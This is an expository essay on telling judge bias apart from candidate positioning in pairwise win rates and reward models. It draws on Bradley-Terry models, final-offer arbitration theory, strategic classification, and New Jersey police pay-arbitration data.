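# Separating judge bias from candidate positioning in pairwise preference data and reward models

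## Pairwise judgments, reward models and two explanations of a high win rate

In a pairwise comparison, a judge reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Companies and researchers use such comparisons to rank and train language models. The judge may be a person, a language model, or a reward model, which is trained on earlier comparisons to score individual answers. People usually summarize the results as a win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge chose a given model's answer.

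Suppose model A beats model B in 70% of comparisons under one judge. The judge may be biased toward A, so that it would pick A's answer more often than not even when B's matches its preferences equally well. Or the judge may be unbiased, and A's developer may have tailored A's answers to this judge, for example by training A on the past choices of similar judges. Both explanations predict the same 70% win rate. Ten times as many comparisons of the same kind would estimate that rate more precisely but wouldn't show which explanation is right, and a short proof confirms this for the general case. Only the first explanation is a reason to correct the judge, because in the second the judge is picking the answers that best match its preferences, as it should.

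### How pairwise data are made

A generator is the model or person that produces an output for judging, and a candidate is one of the two outputs in a comparison. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, divide the process of creating pairwise data into four parts: a distribution of prompts, one generator, a second generator (sometimes the same model), and the probability that the judge prefers one candidate to the other. The dataset's builder chooses the prompts and generators, but nobody can specify the preference probability in advance, because it depends on the setting in which the choices are collected. The win rate of generator A against generator B is the average probability that the judge prefers A's candidate to B's, taken over the prompts and both generators' outputs.

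*Lecture 2* of Lambert's course on training from human feedback gives an example in which the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One candidate answer names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other attributes the color to light interacting with "the atmosphere and stuff". The annotator picks the Rayleigh answer, and the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer are added to the dataset as one record.

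Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that interfaces for collecting preferences vary. Some use a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, while others use an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. Developers commonly reduce these ratings to a choice between the two answers before training. Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers, offers a tie button. A language-model judge gets written instructions to be impartial, explain its reasoning and finish with a verdict of A, B or tie. In all of these, the chosen answer is only better than the other one shown, and both may be wrong.

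The win rate has a theoretical justification. Zhang and Ranganath prove that it is, up to an increasing transformation of the preference probabilities, the only evaluation of a generator that respects both the judge's preferences and how often each prompt and output occurs. Measuring anything beyond the win rate requires data or assumptions from outside the comparisons.

### From choices to scores

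A win rate describes a pair of generators. To train a model, a developer needs a score for a single answer, including answers that no judge has ever compared. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. It gives every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and sets the probability that the judge prefers $y$ to $y'$ at

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}.$$

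The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The difference between two scores equals the log-odds that one answer beats the other. An answer that wins 70% of the time scores $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$ higher than its rival.

Bradley-Terry makes a strong assumption about how judges behave. In an example from Zhang and Ranganath, a first answer beats a second 60% of the time, and the second beats a third 70% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds add (0.41 + 0.85 ≈ 1.25), so the first must beat the third about 77.8% of the time. Real judges may prefer the first to the third at a different rate.

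A reward model is usually a language model with an extra output layer that produces one number at the end of an answer. For a record with chosen answer $y^+$ and rejected answer $y^-$, its training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-)\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights. If the model already scores the chosen answer 0.85 higher, the loss on that record is 0.36. If it has the pair the wrong way round by the same margin, the loss is 1.20. Training lowers the total over all records.

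*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences and points out that adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to one prompt therefore leaves every predicted choice unchanged. So a score of 2 means nothing by itself and can't be compared with a 3 on another prompt.

The loss takes in a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, but not which generator wrote each answer or who judged them. Training recovers something very close to a win rate. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) states the theorem for an ideal case, with unlimited comparisons and a score free to take any value for each answer. In that case, the fitted scores rank the answers to a prompt exactly by their average probability of beating a randomly drawn candidate. The scores therefore reflect whatever mixture of judge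 bias and candidate positioning produced the choices.

### From scores back to generators

The simplest use of a reward model is selection. In best-of-N sampling, a generator produces N answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In Lambert's lecture, four answers to one prompt score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so the developer keeps the first. Rejection sampling adds a step: the developer fine-tunes the generator on the selected answers, so that its later answers resemble them. Lambert suggests generating 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt, because selecting from too few is noisy.

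Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the generator $\pi$ directly, to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big).$$

The KL term measures how far the generator's distribution over answers has drifted from that of the starting model $\pi_{\text{base}}$, and a larger $\beta$ makes the penalty for drift smaller relative to the reward. The best generator under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a factor proportional to $e^{\beta r(x,y)}$. If the starting model gives two answers equally often and their scores differ by 0.85, which corresponds to a 70:30 preference, the trained generator gives them in a ratio of 7 to 3 with $\beta = 1$ and about 69 to 1 with $\beta = 5$. This is why Halpern and colleagues warn that errors that look minor in the reward model can become large in the generator.

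Answers shaped to judges' preferences are therefore common. A developer who trains or filters a generator against a reward model moves its answers toward what the judges behind that reward model liked. When a similar judge later compares that generator with one that wasn't trained or filtered this way, we should expect the first to have a high win rate whether or not the judge is biased toward it.

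### Standards, positioning and bias

A *judge's standard* is the output, or the point on a scale, that the judge would prefer to all others in a given case. In a chilli contest, for example, it might be a heat of about 6 on a ten-point scale. The standard for text has many dimensions (length, caution, detail, tone) and changes from prompt to prompt, so a single number is a simplification.

*Candidate positioning* is where a candidate lies relative to the judge's standard. A pot at 5 is well positioned for this judge, and a pot at 9 is badly positioned. Positioning doesn't depend on motive. A cook who has always made her chilli at 6 and has never heard of the judge is as well positioned as anyone can be. Similarly, a model may do well under a judge just because it answers well.

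*Anticipation* is a narrower kind of positioning, one that depends on what the generator, or whoever trained or selected it, expects the judge to prefer. A cook who halves the chillies because she remembers that last year's winner was mild is anticipating. Anticipation also occurs if the cook has no judge in mind but her manager tastes ten pots and enters the one closest to last year's winner, which is a form of best-of-N sampling. Positioning counts as anticipation if the entry would have been different had the people behind it expected a different judge.

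Suppose two pots are both at 6, and the judge picks her brother's seven times out of ten. This is *source bias*, a tendency to favour one generator's candidate over another's that is equally close to the judge's standard. Equal closeness matters because choosing the brother's pot at 6 over a rival's at 9 would not be evidence of bias. Among language-model judges, the best-known suspected source bias is self-preference, a tendency to favour outputs of the judge's own model or family.

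A judge can treat cooks fairly and still choose badly. Suppose the winning pot goes to a primary-school fair, where most of the eaters would like a 2. The judge then has a *misplaced standard*, one that differs from what the people relying on the judge want. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example from preference data, where a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Many effects that the literature calls biases are also misplaced standards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists "verbosity bias", a preference for longer answers even where the extra text is irrelevant. This preference helps any generator that writes at length, whoever made it, so it counts as a misplaced standard and not as source bias.

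### Order bias and how to remove it

Language-model judges often favour the candidate they see first, or the one they see last. The literature mostly calls this "position bias", but *order bias* is a clearer name because the effect has nothing to do with candidate positioning. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the bias is most pronounced when the two candidates are close in quality.

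A fixed correction for each judge probably wouldn't hold. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimated position bias for three judges on a stream of text summaries and found almost none in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a moderate preference for the last candidate in GPT-4o-mini and a strong one in Claude-Haiku-4.5. Yet *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the *first* candidate, which won the majority of repeated trials on 21 of 29 questions. The set of questions is small, but the result suggests that the direction of the bias depends on the task and the wording of the instructions as well as on the model.

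The remedy is to show the judge both orders. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) queries the judge twice about each pair, once in each order, and counts a judgment as inconsistent unless the verdict reverses with the order. On a sample of 1,120 pairs, 25.3% of judgments were inconsistent for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and 76.2% for the much weaker Llama3-8B-Instruct. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests judges on answers that contain advertising, still finds a mean error of 31.4% after a swap across eight judges.

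*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends recording a tie when the verdicts from the two orders conflict. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) uses a similar rule, in which a candidate wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders. Randomising the order takes less computation and balances the effect on average, though the order may still influence any single verdict.

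Suppose the judge in the opening case picks A's answer 80% of the time when it comes first and 60% of the time when it comes second. The 20-point difference is due to order, and averaging the two rates to get 70% removes that effect. But A's answer has the same author and content in either order, so swapping the order doesn't remove source bias or the effect of candidate positioning.

### Who is misled

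The 70% win rate alone does not show that A is better. If source bias produced it, the lead should disappear under a judge without that bias. If anticipation produced it, the lead is real by this judge's standard but may shrink or reverse under a judge with a different one. Readers of a leaderboard that relies on one judge cannot tell which of these to expect.

An auditor who sees the 70% win rate might attribute it to judge bias and subtract 0.85 from A's log-odds in every comparison. If A won because its answers were closer to the judge's standard, this correction creates a bias against A where none existed. The opposite error, missing a real bias, is harder to notice. If a judge is biased toward B by 0.85 and A's better positioning is worth the same 0.85, A wins 50% of comparisons and the judge appears unbiased.

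Confusing the two explanations does the most harm to the developer of a reward model, because training can magnify the mistake. The reward model receives only text, so it can learn a judge's bias toward A only through features that mark text as A's, such as stock phrases, layout or habitual openings. Generators trained against it then adopt those features without getting any closer to the judge's standard. If A's answers won because they were well positioned, the reward model has learned something about the standard itself, and training moves generators toward that standard, which is what the developer wanted unless the standard is misplaced. Discounting A's wins is a sensible correction for source bias, but if A was merely closer to the standard, discounting them discards the information that the developer paid the judges to provide.

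## Why a win rate cannot tell bias from positioning

The simplest model of the two explanations comes from pay disputes. Under *final-offer arbitration*, an employer and a union that cannot agree on a raise each submit one figure, and an arbitrator must impose one of them unchanged. The arbitrator is a judge and the offers are candidates. Because the offers are numbers, we can easily tell which is closer to the judge's standard. *Models of Arbitrator Behavior* (Ashenfelter and Bloom, 1983) sets out a model of the arbitrator's choice that works for any judge whose standard is a point on a scale.

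### The nearest-candidate model

Two candidates have positions $L$ and $U$ on a scale, with $L$ below $U$. The scale might be a percentage raise, the heat of a chilli or the length of an answer. The judge has a standard $a$ on the same scale and picks whichever candidate is nearer to it, so the lower candidate wins whenever $a$ is below the midpoint $(L+U)/2$.

Outsiders don't see $a$, and it varies, because judges differ and because one judge's standard shifts from case to case. Suppose it follows a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ (the spread). Then

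$$P(\text{lower wins}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{(L+U)/2 - m}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$.

With $m = 0$ and $s = 1$, positions are measured in standard deviations from the expected standard. Candidates at 0.2 and 1.5 have a midpoint of 0.85, and $\Phi(0.85) \approx 0.80$, so the candidate at 0.2 wins about 80% of the time under an unbiased judge. If the candidates are at −1.5 and 1.5, the midpoint is 0 and each wins half the time.

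In the formula, only the midpoint between the candidates matters. Candidates at −3 and 4.7 also have a midpoint of 0.85, so the lower one also wins 80% of the time, although both are usually far from what the judge prefers. A high win rate shows at most that a candidate tends to be nearer to the judge's preference than its rival.

Some judges may not have a fixed standard before they see the candidates. In *Learning in Equilibrium Models of Arbitration*, Gibbons (1988) analyses arbitrators who learn from the offers, because the employer and the union know things about the workplace that an arbitrator doesn't. The arbitrator's preferred settlement is then a weighted average of the offers' midpoint and a figure based on the public facts. Ashenfelter and Bloom point out that this kind of averaging doesn't change an even-handed judge's choice, because a standard that moves part of the way toward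 the midpoint stays on the same side of it. The nearest-candidate rule therefore applies to these judges too, but we can't tell from their choices how much the candidates shifted their standards.

### Adding source bias

Ashenfelter and Bloom represent bias as a weight $\alpha$ on the distance to one of the candidates. The lower candidate wins if

$$\alpha\,(a - L) < U - a.$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this is the nearest-candidate rule. With $\alpha$ below 1 the judge forgives part of the lower candidate's distance, and with $\alpha$ above 1 it exaggerates that distance. Collecting the terms in $a$ gives $a(1+\alpha) < \alpha L + U$, so the lower candidate now wins whenever $a$ falls below a new cut-off,

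$$c = \frac{\alpha L + U}{1 + \alpha},$$

and its win rate is $\Phi\big((c-m)/s\big)$.

The candidates at −1.5 and 1.5 split the wins evenly under an unbiased judge. If the judge instead counts the lower candidate's distance at 28% of its true size ($\alpha = 0.28$), the cut-off moves from 0 to $(-0.42 + 1.5)/1.28 \approx 0.84$, and the lower candidate wins 80% of the time. Good positioning produced the same win rate with candidates at 0.2 and 1.5.

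The rule above uses signed distances, as *Arbitrator Behavior in Public Sector Wage Disputes* (Bloom, 1987) does. Ashenfelter and Bloom's own version uses absolute distances, $\alpha|a-L| < |U-a|$, which gives a different answer when the judge's standard is far above both candidates. For example, a judge with a standard of 3 is 4.5 away from the candidate at −1.5 and 1.5 away from the other. The discount reduces the 4.5 to 1.26, so the judge picks the lower candidate even though it is three times as far away. Standards that high are rare and add only about 0.4 percentage points to the 80%.

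Signed and absolute distances give very different results for close pairs. Suppose the candidates are at 0.5 and 0.6, again with $\alpha = 0.28$. With signed distances, the lower candidate wins 72% of the time, barely more than the 71% it would win without bias. With absolute distances, it wins 98%, because most standards are about equally far from both candidates, so the discount determines the winner. The absolute-distance result fits the definition of source bias better, since the bias should show when two candidates are equally close.

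It also fits a brand experiment in *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026), which asked three language models to recommend one of ten skincare products, one from a real brand and nine invented. When all ten had the same rating, price, reviews and ingredients, the models picked the real brand in all 670 trials. But an invented product rated about 0.075 stars higher won half the time. So a bias can decide every choice between equal candidates and still be offset by a small difference in a feature the judge selects for. A single number such as $\alpha$ is a convenient summary, but a real judge's bias may not have that form.

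### Why more comparisons don't help

The two 80% cases are examples of a general fact. Take any win rate $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, and let $c = m + s\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ be the cut-off that produces it. For any two candidates on either side of $c$, the weight

$$\alpha = \frac{U - c}{c - L}$$

puts the cut-off exactly there. This weight is always positive, so some degree of bias can reconcile any such pair of positions with the win rate. For a win rate of 80%, the cut-off is about 0.85, and the following combinations all fit:

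| Lower candidate | Upper candidate | Weight α | Lower's win rate with no bias | What produces the 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.00 | 80% | positioning alone |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.48 | 69% | positioning and bias together |
| −1.5 | 1.5 | 0.28 | 50% | bias alone |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.86 | 84% | positioning, despite a bias against the winner |

The last row may be the most troublesome for an auditor, because the judge is biased *against* the candidate that wins four times out of five.

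More comparisons of the same kind cannot narrow down the combinations in the table. If the lower candidate wins $k$ of $n$ independent comparisons, the probability of that sequence of results is $p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$. The positions, the bias and the judge's standard affect this probability only through $p$. Any given dataset is therefore equally probable under two combinations with the same $p$, so no statistical method can distinguish them, however large $n$ is.

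The same ambiguity arises in a Bradley-Terry model with a bias term, which doesn't require a line or a normal distribution. The log-odds that A beats B equal the difference in how well the two candidates suit the judge, plus a bonus for A. An 80% win rate fixes the sum at 1.39, but the difference and the bonus could be 1.39 and 0, 0 and 1.39, or 2 and −0.61.

An analyst needs information about the candidates' positions to tell bias from positioning. If the positions can be measured and vary from case to case, the formula for the cut-off predicts how strongly the win rate responds to each candidate's position, and the ratio of the two responses is $\alpha$. Ashenfelter and Bloom used this method to test New Jersey's police-pay arbitrators for bias.

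In practice, people often judge informally whether a losing record reflects bias or positioning. Trainor's *Final-Offer Arbitration*, an undergraduate paper that draws on press reports, describes how the United States beat Canada in three corporate tax arbitrations between 2010 and 2012, under the same winner-takes-all choice between two figures. Tax experts in both countries blamed Canada for asking for too much, based on what they knew about the claims. The 3–0 record alone is equally compatible with a panel that favoured the Americans.

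Bloom describes a similar confusion in conventional arbitration, where the arbitrator may impose any figure. Awards there tend to fall near the middle of the two offers. This may be because arbitrators split the difference without looking at the facts, as critics concluded, or because the parties guess what the arbitrator will award and place their offers on either side of it. In the second case, the award would fall near the middle even if the arbitrator ignored the offers.

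### Why candidates cluster

If candidates were positioned at random, the effect of positioning would average out over many cases. But generators have incentives to move their candidates toward the judge's standard, and how far they move them depends on their information and objectives.

Suppose first that everyone knows the arbitrator's standard is exactly 0, and that the offers start at −1.5 and 1.5. The union can win by coming down to 1.4. The employer can then win by coming up to −1.3, and so on until both are at 0. Ashenfelter and Bloom credit Crawford with the observation that the parties either agree on the arbitrator's preferred figure or see the arbitrator impose it. *Compulsory Arbitration, Arbitral Risk and Negotiated Settlements* (Crawford, 1982) shows that without uncertainty about the arbitrator, final-offer and conventional arbitration have the same effect on negotiated settlements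 under very general conditions, even when the parties bargain over several issues.

Generators optimized only to win still converge when the standard is uncertain. In the example above, the candidate at 1.5 loses 80% of the time to its rival at 0.2. If it moved to 0.21, it would lose only 58% of the time, and if it moved just past its rival to 0.19, it would win 58% of the time. The rival can respond in the same way. These moves stop only when both candidates are at the median of the judge's possible standards, where each wins half the time. Harold Hotelling described this logic in 1929 for shops competing along a street, and Anthony Downs applied it in 1957 to political parties competing for voters.

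A union and an employer care about the raise as well as the win. A union that wins with an offer of nothing has gained nothing. Farber (1980), in *An Analysis of Final-Offer Arbitration*, worked out what such parties do when they are uncertain about the arbitrator, and Gibbons gives a compact version of the argument for parties that are neutral toward risk. Write $M$ for the midpoint of the offers, $F$ for the cumulative distribution of the arbitrator's standard and $f$ for its density. The expected award is

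$$L\,F(M) + U\,\big(1 - F(M)\big).$$

The union wants this to be as high as possible and the employer wants it as low as possible. If the union raises its offer by a small amount $\varepsilon$, it gains $\varepsilon$ in the cases it wins, which have probability $1 - F(M)$. But the midpoint also rises by $\varepsilon/2$, so the union loses some cases that it would have won. These have probability $f(M)\,\varepsilon/2$, and each costs it the whole gap $U - L$. The union stops raising its offer when gain and loss are equal, and the same reasoning applies to the employer:

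$$1 - F(M) = \tfrac{1}{2}(U-L)\,f(M), \qquad F(M) = \tfrac{1}{2}(U-L)\,f(M).$$

The right-hand sides are the same, so $F(M) = 1 - F(M) = \tfrac12$. The midpoint is at the median of the arbitrator's possible standards, and the gap between the offers is $U - L = 1/f(M)$. For a normal distribution the density at the median is $1/(s\sqrt{2\pi})$, which gives

$$U - L = \sqrt{2\pi}\,s \approx 2.5\,s.$$

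With $m = 0$ and $s = 1$, the offers are at about −1.25 and 1.25. Each wins half the time, and neither is close to the arbitrator's most likely standard. Brams and Merrill (1983), in *Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration*, similarly found that for most common distributions, equilibrium offers, when they exist, are symmetric about the median and at least two standard deviations apart. They concluded that the procedure might fail to make the parties converge, which was its purpose.

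This conclusion depends on the rules and on the model of the arbitrator. *Response to "Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration"* argues that the procedure is very effective under a different model of how arbitrators behave. *Binding Versus Final-Offer Arbitration* describes a modified procedure in which convergence on the median is again an equilibrium if the distribution is symmetric with a single peak. So there is no universal distance at which informed candidates should be positioned.

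Equal win rates also depend on the two parties having similar attitudes to risk. Farber shows that the more risk-averse party makes the more reasonable offer and is more likely to win. If the employer stays at −1.25 while a more risk-averse union comes down to 0.5, the union wins 65% of the time under an unbiased arbitrator. The union still does worse on average, because the expected award falls from 0 to about −0.12. An observer who saw only the 65% win rate might conclude that arbitrators favour unions.

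A laboratory experiment supports the general direction of the theory more than its exact numbers. In *Final Offer Arbitration with Asymmetric Evidence* (Kim, Promi and colleagues, 2025), people submitted final offers in disputes where the arbitrator's likely standard depended on how strong each side's case was. When the relative strength of the cases changed, the offers mostly moved as the theory predicts. The journal version reports that offers were generally less aggressive than predicted, and came closer to the prediction when the arbitrator's standard varied less. Participants also became more aggressive as the arbitrator's likely standard shifted in their favour. Someone with a strong case may therefore ask for more and win less often than the case would otherwise allow. So even when the whole task is to anticipate the arbitrator, an observer shouldn't infer positions from theory if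 they can be measured.

Language models probably fall between these cases. A preference dataset or a leaderboard records only wins, which should push competing generators toward the median judge. The KL penalty in reinforcement learning works against this by pulling a generator back toward its starting point. It loosely resembles the union's reluctance to win with a low figure, except that the union's reluctance pulls toward an extreme.

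### Measuring inflation against a blind benchmark

To say how much anticipation contributed to a win rate, we need a comparison without it. A *blind candidate* is one whose generator had no information about the judge that will choose, and neither did anyone who trained the generator or selected among its outputs. An *informed candidate* comes from a process that did have such information. *Win-rate inflation* for generator A is the difference

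$$I_A = W_A(\text{observed}) - W_A(\text{both candidates blind}),$$

where $W_A$ is A's win rate against B and the judge and the prompts are the same in both terms.

Suppose the judge is unbiased and the blind candidates are at −1.5 and 1.5, so each generator wins half the time. Then A learns what the judge tends to like and moves to 0.2. Its win rate rises to 80%, so its inflation is 30 percentage points.

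If there are no ties, A's and B's win rates add up to 100%, so B's inflation is −30 points. Two generators can't both have inflated win rates against each other. Inflation requires asymmetry, which means that one side has to gain more from anticipation than the other. If both anticipate equally well, the result can be the opposite of inflation. Consider a pair in which A is the better generator to begin with. Its blind candidate is at −0.6 and B's is at 1.6, and anticipation takes a candidate nine tenths of the way to the expected standard:

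| Who anticipates | A's position | B's position | A's win rate | A's inflation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −0.60 | 1.60 | 69% | 0 |
| Only A | −0.06 | 1.60 | 78% | +9 |
| Only B | −0.60 | 0.16 | 41% | −28 |
| Both | −0.06 | 0.16 | 52% | −17 |

When both generators anticipate the judge, A's lead almost disappears, although A is still better when neither knows anything about the judge. A leaderboard of models that have all adapted to the same judge could show near-ties for this reason. The weaker generator also has more to gain here because it starts further away.

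The convergence toward one half holds for an unbiased judge. A judge's source bias matters most when the candidates are nearly identical, as the pair at 0.5 and 0.6 showed. Equal anticipation can therefore hide differences in quality while exposing bias.

Chu and Hou took the ten products with equal specifications and gave some of the invented ones descriptions that cited made-up clinical evidence, while keeping the real brand's description neutral. The real brand's share of recommendations fell from 100% to 19.8% when one rival cited such evidence, but rose to 55.0% when three rivals did, 75.4% when six did, and 93.8% when all nine did. Chu and Hou's explanation is that a claim made by every rival no longer distinguishes any of them, so the models return to recommending the familiar brand.

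These were choices among ten products, so the shares don't translate into pairwise win rates. The recovery is also a problem for the simple model, because each of the nine rivals still had the claims that the real brand lacked, and a judge with a fixed standard should have kept preferring them. The models' standard seems to have depended on the whole set of candidates. A blind benchmark may therefore also have to hold the number and kind of competitors constant.

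The blind win rate doesn't measure bias either, because removing anticipation doesn't remove the positioning that generators have without trying. If A wins 69% of blind comparisons, source bias and good answers are both possible explanations. The blind benchmark isolates one component of the win rate, and the other needs a separate measurement.

### The objection that the preference is real

One can reasonably object to the word "inflation", because the judge compared two outputs and picked the one it preferred. If a cook learns that a judge likes mild food and makes a mild chilli, the judge really does enjoy it more. Restaurants routinely cater to their customers' tastes in this way, and we don't usually call their popularity inflated.

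The objection is right about the judge's choice. An informed candidate that wins under an unbiased judge wins because it is nearer to the judge's standard, and the definition of inflation doesn't imply that the judge made a mistake. If the only goal is to please this judge, the observed win rate is the right measure, regardless of what produced it.

A high win rate does not show that the judge favours the winning source, although people often conclude this. In the example with candidates at 0.2 and 1.5, the judge treats both sources identically and one still wins 80% of the time.

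A high win rate with one judge also doesn't show that the winner is better in general, or that other judges would agree. Suppose a second unbiased judge has an expected standard of 2 instead of 0, with the same spread. The candidate at 0.2, which won 80% of the time with the first judge, wins only $\Phi(0.85 - 2) \approx 12.5\%$ of the time with the second, even though both judges have real preferences.

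Chu and Hou compared a real brand with an invented one whose description cited clinical evidence, at three levels of intensity. With the most aggressive claims, the invented brand won 92.5% of the time under GPT-4o-mini and 8.8% under Claude Sonnet. With moderate claims, it won 68.8% and 55.0%. A seller who tuned the text on GPT-4o-mini would have chosen the aggressive version and lost most comparisons under Claude. Chu and Hou treat the way win rates change with intensity as exploratory because they tested only three levels, but an 84-point difference between two judges on the aggressive version is hard to dismiss.

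A blind win rate may not carry over to other judges either. Blind candidates at −1.5 and 1.5 split evenly under the judge centred on 0, but the one at 1.5 wins 98% of the time under the judge centred on 2. The blind benchmark only shows how much of a result depended on information about one judge. When that share is large, the result is worth testing on another judge before relying on it.

### Anticipation that improves the output and anticipation that doesn't

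Inflation can also come from a desirable change. In response to a judge that checks sources, one model may start checking them itself, while another may add citations that look right. If both gain 30 points, their inflation is the same by definition.

Research on *strategic classification*, the study of how people adapt to the rules used to judge them, makes this distinction precise. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) separates the decision $\hat{Y}$ from the quality $Y$ that the decision is supposed to track. An adaptation is *gaming* if it changes the decision but not the quality, and *improvement* if it also raises the quality. In the paper's running example, a software company screens applicants partly on their open-source contributions, and applicants who find out contribute more. This is improvement if contributing makes people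 better programmers. If skilled programmers merely tend to contribute more, it is gaming, because the extra contributions change who gets through the filter but not how skilled anyone is.

Formally, they define the improvement that a rule $f$ produces as

$$I(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[Y_{\text{after adapting to } f}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[Y\big],$$

and they note that this is a treatment effect, with exposure to the rule as the treatment. Win-rate inflation has the same structure. The treatment there is information about the judge, and the outcome is winning. One experiment with blind and informed candidates could therefore measure both effects, as long as the experimenter also has a measure of quality that doesn't come from the judge. If the win rate goes up by 30 points and the quality measure doesn't move, the anticipation was gaming.

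In the one-dimensional model, the difference between bias and positioning depends on whether the judge's standard is misplaced. Suppose a generator shifts its output from −1.5 to 0.2 to get closer to the judge's standard, which is expected to be near 0. If the people who rely on the judge also want 0, the output improves, because its distance from what they want falls from 1.5 to 0.2. If they want −2, the same move increases that distance from 0.5 to 2.2. The win rate rises from 50% to 80% in both cases.

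Chu and Hou's product descriptions are gaming by construction, because the specifications stayed the same and the clinical evidence they claimed didn't exist. Averaged over the three models, the claims had about the same effect as an extra 0.17 stars in the product's rating or a 15.3% discount.

*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) gives some support to the idea that a judge can prevent gaming by looking only at features that contribute to quality. If people are willing to adapt enough, a classifier that uses causal features moves them away from the ambiguous cases and makes fewer errors, while one that relies on spurious correlations encourages gaming.

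But Miller and colleagues show that the features a judge uses don't determine whether people improve or game the judge. They construct a case in which the rule depends only on a by-product of quality and people improve anyway, because raising the by-product together with its underlying cause takes less effort than raising it alone. A judge who rewards neat worked steps in a mathematics answer might have the same effect. Neat steps don't make an answer correct, but if the easiest way to produce convincing steps is to solve the problem, candidates who anticipate this judge will give more correct answers. If faking the steps becomes easier, candidates will game the same judge more, even though its instructions haven't changed.

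Miller and colleagues also prove that designing a rule that reliably improves quality is at least as hard as discovering the causal relationships between the features and quality. A developer therefore can't tell from a judge's instructions alone whether generators that adapt to the judge will get better, and has to measure how their quality changes.

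## How pay arbitration separated biased arbitrators from cautious offers

Between 1978 and 1980, New Jersey's police unions won 65% to 73% of the pay disputes in which an arbitrator had to impose one side's final offer. Some people therefore doubted that the arbitrators were impartial. It was possible to check because New Jersey had two things that most pairwise data lack: arbitrators' reports that gave both offers as numbers, and cases in which the same arbitrators could award any raise they liked.

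### One panel, two procedures

Since 1968, New Jersey had let public employees organise and bargain but not strike. Negotiations often continued long after towns had closed their budgets. The Fire and Police Arbitration Act of 1977 set a deadline. A union and an employer who missed it had to use final-offer arbitration, with all economic issues in a single package, unless both agreed to conventional arbitration, in which the arbitrator sets the raise freely. Ashenfelter and Bloom (1983), in *The Pitfalls in Judging Arbitrator Impartiality by Win-Loss Tallies Under Final-Offer Arbitration*, point out that the same panel of arbitrators handled both procedures over the same period.

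In 1980, the raises that arbitrators set freely averaged 8.26%. In the final-offer cases, the average union offer was 8.54%, 0.28 points above that average, and the average employer offer was 5.70%, 2.56 points below it. If the freely set raises reflect what arbitrators thought was right, the unions won because their offers were closer to it.

The nearest-candidate model turns these figures into a predicted win rate. The midpoint of the two average offers is 7.12%, and the free awards had a standard deviation of 2.14 points, so an unbiased arbitrator should pick the employer's offer with probability

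$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{7.12 - 8.26}{2.14}\right) = \Phi(-0.53) \approx 0.30.$$

Employers actually won 26.6% of the 109 final-offer cases, and chance alone could easily produce a three-point difference in a sample that size. If bias alone had produced the unions' high win rate, the arbitrators' standard would have been near the midpoint, and the free awards should have averaged about 7.1%.

The same calculation works for the other two years, using the averages that Ashenfelter and Bloom collected (all raises are percentage increases in total compensation):

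| | 1978 | 1979 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average employer offer | 5.01 | 6.51 | 5.70 |
| Average union offer | 7.14 | 8.29 | 8.54 |
| Average free award (standard deviation) | 6.55 (2.23) | 8.59 (2.32) | 8.26 (2.14) |
| Final-offer cases | 123 | 92 | 109 |
| Free-award cases | 47 | 20 | 32 |
| Employer wins predicted without bias | 42% | 30% | 30% |
| Employer wins observed | 31.7% | 34.8% | 26.6% |

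This check is rough because it replaces a hundred different pairs of offers with one average pair and relies on few free awards. The 1980 average comes from 32 cases and has a standard error of about 0.4 points, which is enough to move the prediction anywhere between 24% and 36%. The prediction for 1978 is ten points too high, though sampling error in both figures could account for that.

The free-award cases may also have differed from the final-offer cases, because both sides had to agree to use a free award. In 1980 the two groups of towns looked similar. The previous police salary averaged \$17,905 in the free-award cases and \$18,136 in the final-offer cases, and tax rates were almost the same. In 1978 the towns with free awards had clearly higher tax rates, so the comparison is weaker for that year.

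### Estimating bias case by case

Ashenfelter and Bloom's main test uses the offers in each case. They fitted a probit model to estimate how the employer's chance of winning rises as the offers rise. The midpoint between the two offers at which employers win half the time is an estimate of the arbitrators' average standard. How steeply the employer's chance rises around that point gives the spread of the arbitrators' standards, because arbitrators who mostly agree will switch sides within a narrow range of offers.

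For 1980, the final-offer choices alone gave an average standard of 8.27% with a spread of 1.48 points, and the free awards gave an average of 8.26% with a spread of 2.10 points. The averages are nearly identical even though they come from different cases and different kinds of decision. The spreads differ more, but a joint test did not reject the hypothesis that the average and the spread were both the same under the two procedures in any of the three years.

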